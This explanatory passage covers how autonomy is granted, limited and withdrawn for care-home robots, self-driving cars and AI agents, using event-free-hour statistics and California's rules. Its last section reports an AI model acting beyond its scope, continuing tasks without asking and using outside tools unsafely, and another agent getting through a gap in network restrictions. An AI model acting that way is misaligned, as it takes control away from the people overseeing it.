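Designers can add one by comparing the capability definition with the concept definition and with the design. In the first comparison, they check that a capability or a named person meets each need. In the second, they list everything the machine can start doing without a human command and check that each item appears in the capability definition, which would find the charging trip. Someone outside the design team should make both comparisons and repeat them whenever a turn of the spiral changes the design.

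This check assumes that the designers decide what the machine does. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire worked with a household robot whose users could create new behaviours by combining existing ones. A fixed list of tasks cannot be complete for such a machine. The definition would have to state the basic actions and the rules for combining them, and the software would have to check each new behaviour before the robot performed it. The researchers provided support for verifying behaviours that users entered, along with checks on the robot's own decision-making.

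## When may the machine be given more autonomy, or less?

A capability definition describes what a machine can do, but its operators may allow it to do less. The office delivery robot may be able to use the lift, while the building's manager forbids it to leave the ground floor until a technician has watched it work for a month. Lifting that restriction changes the robot's permission without changing its capability. Similarly, a hospital may require a new surgeon who could operate alone to have a senior colleague in the room.

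SACE stops at deployment, so designers need another source of rules for widening or narrowing a machine's permissions once it is operating. Two frameworks published in 2026 propose such rules, one for robots and the other for AI software.

### Permission for one robot, one task and one site

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose three checks for robots in places such as care homes. The first tests the AI model against a safety benchmark, and the second has an independent body assess the whole robot. In the third, the site's operator and a named responsible person permit one robot to do one class of task at one site. The same robot might therefore move goods by itself in a warehouse but need a supervisor in a care home.

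The levels of permission run from A0, where a person operates the robot remotely, to A5, where it works without supervision or limits. Eide and Holt don't allow any robot to reach A5, because they think the available evidence can't support it. They also cap the level for some kinds of work, however well the robot scores in its tests. A robot that physically helps people can't go above A2 and needs live supervision. A robot that learns on site can't go above A3, while one with frozen software can reach A4.

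Their main example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home. It starts with a provisional grant at A2, under supervision. To earn A3, at which it would work by itself under set conditions, it needs:

- at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of its behaviour
- a fallback that works correctly at least 98% of the time
- no unresolved incident as serious as a near miss or a minor injury

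In the fallback, the robot takes these steps in this order: it secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. If it gets out of trouble by luck instead, that counts against it in deciding how much autonomy it should have.

If the robot stops meeting the conditions for its grant, the grant is automatically suspended and drops by one level. A near miss or minor injury also triggers suspension, and an injury that needs treatment ends the grant. Automatic withdrawal makes sense because a manager who relies on the robot to serve lunch has a reason to wait for another week of data before withdrawing the grant. But the rule leaves unclear whether a suspended robot stops altogether or continues at the lower level, which the care home needs to know to plan who will carry the meals.

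### Permission for AI software

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for AI agents, software that plans and takes actions towards a goal, at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what the agent can do, from C1 to C5. This rating sets the highest level of autonomy they may allow, from A1 to A5. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they try the next level down. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

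The company has applied this to two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Reviewers rated it C4, meaning it can pursue a goal through many steps, but limited it to A3, where a person supervises and approves important actions, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could act at A3, but it may only give advice (A2) because its conclusions are hard to check against known facts and a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

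The two frameworks use the same labels with different meanings. A3 means conditional autonomy for Eide and Holt's robot and supervised action for ExxonMobil's software, so a capability definition that cites a level should also name the framework.

| | Eide and Holt | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a grant | Supervised hours, intervention rate, fallback reliability and incidents | Ratings of capability and risk, with no numerical thresholds |
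| Main limits | Human contact, type of site and how the robot learns | Capability, possible harm and whether people can reverse an action |
| Withdrawal | Automatic when the robot misses a threshold or has a serious enough incident | Possible at any time, but with no fixed trigger |
| Testing | None yet; the thresholds are proposals | Two systems in use, with no measured effect on safety |

Zheng and colleagues' two deployments show that reviewers can use the framework to reach a decision. Zheng and colleagues also write that the deployments demonstrate its effectiveness in managing risk. This claim is too strong, because the paper doesn't compare incidents with and without the framework and leaves evaluation to future work. Eide and Holt, who published their scheme through their company, Wybe Labs, without peer review, are more cautious. They call their thresholds informed proposals that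 others should revise as evidence becomes available.

### What event-free hours can show

A threshold such as 400 hours looks reassuringly exact, but its value depends on how rare an event the hours can rule out. Suppose dangerous events happen independently, at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. After *T* hours without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about

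*r* = 3 ÷ *T*

For 2,000 hours, this gives 1.5 events per 1,000 hours. A car with that rate would still have about a one in twenty chance of having no events in 2,000 hours, so a clean record over that period rules out such a car with only about 95% confidence.

| Hours without an event | 95% upper bound on the rate | How a developer might collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7.5 per 1,000 hours | One robot working 8 hours a day for 50 days |
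| 2,000 | 1.5 per 1,000 hours | One car driving 50,000 miles at an average of 25 mph |
| 300,000 | 1 per 100,000 hours | 100 cars driving 10 hours a day for 300 days |

The second row matches a California rule. According to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' notice *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an ordinary car must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before its maker can test it without one. That distance is enough to expose a car that often makes dangerous mistakes, but it provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes, since road deaths in the United States occur roughly once every 80 million miles.

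If one event occurs, a developer needs about 474,000 hours, instead of 300,000, to support a rate below one in 100,000 hours.

Eide and Holt's thresholds have the same problem. A limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows the robot one intervention in 400 hours. Even if it has none in that time, the 95% upper bound on its intervention rate is 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Supporting the limit with the same confidence would take 1,200 hours without an intervention. A robot that needed one intervention every 100 hours on average, four times the limit, would still pass the 400-hour test about 9% of the time.

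To support the fallback threshold of 98% reliability, the robot has to use its fallback correctly about 150 times in a row. A good robot may not need its fallback that often in a year, so testers would have to trigger it themselves, for example by blocking the robot's path or cutting its connection.

Supervised operation is therefore much better for showing that a machine is unsafe than for proving that it is safe. If the meal robot needs rescuing five times in its first 100 hours, the care home can reject it at once. For harm that is rare but severe, the case for more autonomy has to rest largely on hazard analysis, deliberate fault tests and simulation.

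### Why few interventions can mislead

The calculation is accurate only if every event is recorded, but an intervention log contains only the errors that the supervisor noticed. If a robot makes ten dangerous errors in 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches four, the log shows 0.4 errors per 100 hours, when the actual rate is 1. The less attentive the supervisor is, the safer the robot appears. An operator who is watching her phone, as in the Tempe crash, will rarely intervene, even if the robot makes many errors.

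Managers can check the supervisors by reviewing a sample of recordings, or by planting harmless faults and counting how many the supervisors catch. A cautious supervisor may also intervene when the machine would have coped, and a company that wants a low intervention rate may discourage its staff from doing so. Eide and Holt count only interventions caused by the robot's behaviour, so somebody has to judge the cause of each one, and it shouldn't be the manager who is hoping for a higher level of autonomy.

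A machine can record some warning signs, such as hard braking by a self-driving car, whether or not a supervisor is watching. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's new rules, requires companies testing self-driving cars to report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 m/s while braking harder than 5 m/s² for half a second or longer. But Uber's car in Tempe barely braked before it hit the pedestrian, so a record of hard braking would have missed the car's most serious error.

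### Updates and new places

The calculation also assumes that future driving hours will resemble past ones. After a software update, the hours already collected come from a program the cars no longer run. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 10 hours a day, collects 7,000 hours a week. If the company updates the software weekly and counts only the current version's hours, the upper bound never falls below about 0.43 events per 1,000 hours.

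Developers can reuse older evidence after an update if they can show that the update didn't change the relevant behaviour. Requiring all new evidence after every update would be too strict, since a new colour on the passenger's screen, for example, doesn't affect braking. It is harder to show that behaviour hasn't changed after retraining a component that learns from data.

Moving a car to a new city weakens the evidence in a similar way, because a perfect record on wide, dry suburban roads may include no encounters with trams. Eide and Holt address this with a rule that hours in a factory don't count towards a grant of autonomy in a care home, and hours in a care home don't count towards one in a private house.

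California requires companies to amend their permits when they make any of seven kinds of change, such as to the level of automation or the days of operation. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules, explains that each change brings further requirements for mileage, documents and the safety case. This burdens companies, but it stops them from using a permit for one set of conditions to operate in others.

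The hours must also be independent, and hours driven by identical cars often aren't. During the San Francisco power cut, many of Waymo's cars needed help at once. A hundred cars with the same software can go months without an event and then have 20 in one evening.

### Removing the safety driver

In November 2026, Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, began testing robotaxis in California without safety drivers. Lucid builds the cars, and Uber will offer the rides. In the previous stage, described in Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads* (2026), the cars drove themselves with a safety driver on board, and only Uber's employees could ride.

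California DMV (2026) lists the conditions for testing this car without a driver:

- Santa Clara and San Mateo counties only
- any time of day or night
- a maximum speed of 45 mph
- dry or wet roads, including light rain and light to moderate fog

The companies began with less than this, testing first in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, all in Santa Clara County, according to Asianet Newsable's *Lucid, Uber Edge Closer To Taking On Tesla's Robotaxi* (2026). They planned to let employees ride next and hoped to admit the public in the first quarter of 2027.

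A safety driver can see that moderate fog has become dense and take over. Without a safety driver, the car or a remote observer has to recognise that the fog has exceeded the car's limit. The supervised miles also reflect how the car and driver performed together. If the driver prevented a crash, the record shows an intervention, and the developer has to work out what the car would have done alone.

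Remote staff can still take part, but California's rules treat remote assistance and remote driving differently. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that a remote driver needs a dedicated permit, while an assistant needs only a valid driving licence. The DMV's public list of conditions for Nuro doesn't show which role the company's remote staff perform. But before driverless testing, a company must explain in its safety case when its cars signal for help, what the remote person can see and how quickly that person responds. It must also report the average and longest connection delays and the tests it ran to show that its operations can tolerate them.

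Other operators have divided the remote work differently. CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas* reports that Motional started driverless taxi rides in the city on 2 December 2026 with fewer than a dozen cars. The company told Reuters that its remote staff never drive, though they can tell a car to avoid a road. AviationPros' *Autonomous Shuttles Begin Driverless Airside Operations at Tallinn Airport* reports that the airport's shuttles still need one remote supervisor for each vehicle.

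Starting with a few cars limits the harm if the evidence turns out to be wrong. Suppose the true rate is 1.5 events per 1,000 hours, the highest that 2,000 event-free hours would allow. Twelve cars driving 10 hours a day would then have an event about every six days, while 4,000 cars would have 60 a day. The developer could stop and correct the smaller fleet after one or two events.

### Restricting and suspending a permit

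Under the 2026 rules, when public safety requires it, the California DMV can limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. In effect, this reduces the cars' operating domain, even if nothing in them has failed. Local emergency officials can also temporarily close an area to self-driving cars, for example around a fire, even though the cars can drive there as well as before. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

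The DMV must immediately suspend, revoke or restrict a testing permit when there is an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a condition that is substantially likely to cause or worsen a severe injury before an investigation can finish. The DMV can therefore act before it knows the cause. To resume testing, the company must describe how it has dealt with the problem.

Under earlier rules, California had already withdrawn permission from Cruise, a large robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its driverless fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, and it agreed. On 2 October, a human driver in the city hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her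 about 6 metres. Pulling over is often a sensible way to reach a minimum-risk condition, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its main reasons were that the cars weren't safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown it a video that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so the suspension sent it back a stage instead of ending its testing.

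Within days, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. It recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 it resumed some driving with people at the wheel, paid federal penalties over its crash reports, and admitted submitting a false report to investigators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

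A software change might have fixed the fault in the car, but it couldn't restore the regulator's confidence in what Cruise reported. Any scheme that grants autonomy based on hours and intervention rates also depends on trust in the developer, who usually collects the figures and benefits from good ones. Eide and Holt propose tamper-evident records for their assessments. These would show whether someone had later changed a figure, but not whether it was recorded honestly.

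### General-purpose AI agents

The delivery robot can't send emails or delete a database, so nobody has to forbid it to. A general-purpose AI model working as an agent on a computer may be able to do both, and many things nobody has thought to list. Its owners therefore have to set its scope largely through permissions, such as which files and accounts it may use and when it must ask first. The model might not stay within them. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking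 the user and sometimes used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to leave tasks unfinished, and Jain described the balance between persistence and staying within scope as difficult. Owners therefore can't rely on instructions alone. They also need controls outside the model, such as withholding the password to a live database. Those controls need testing too, because another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions.
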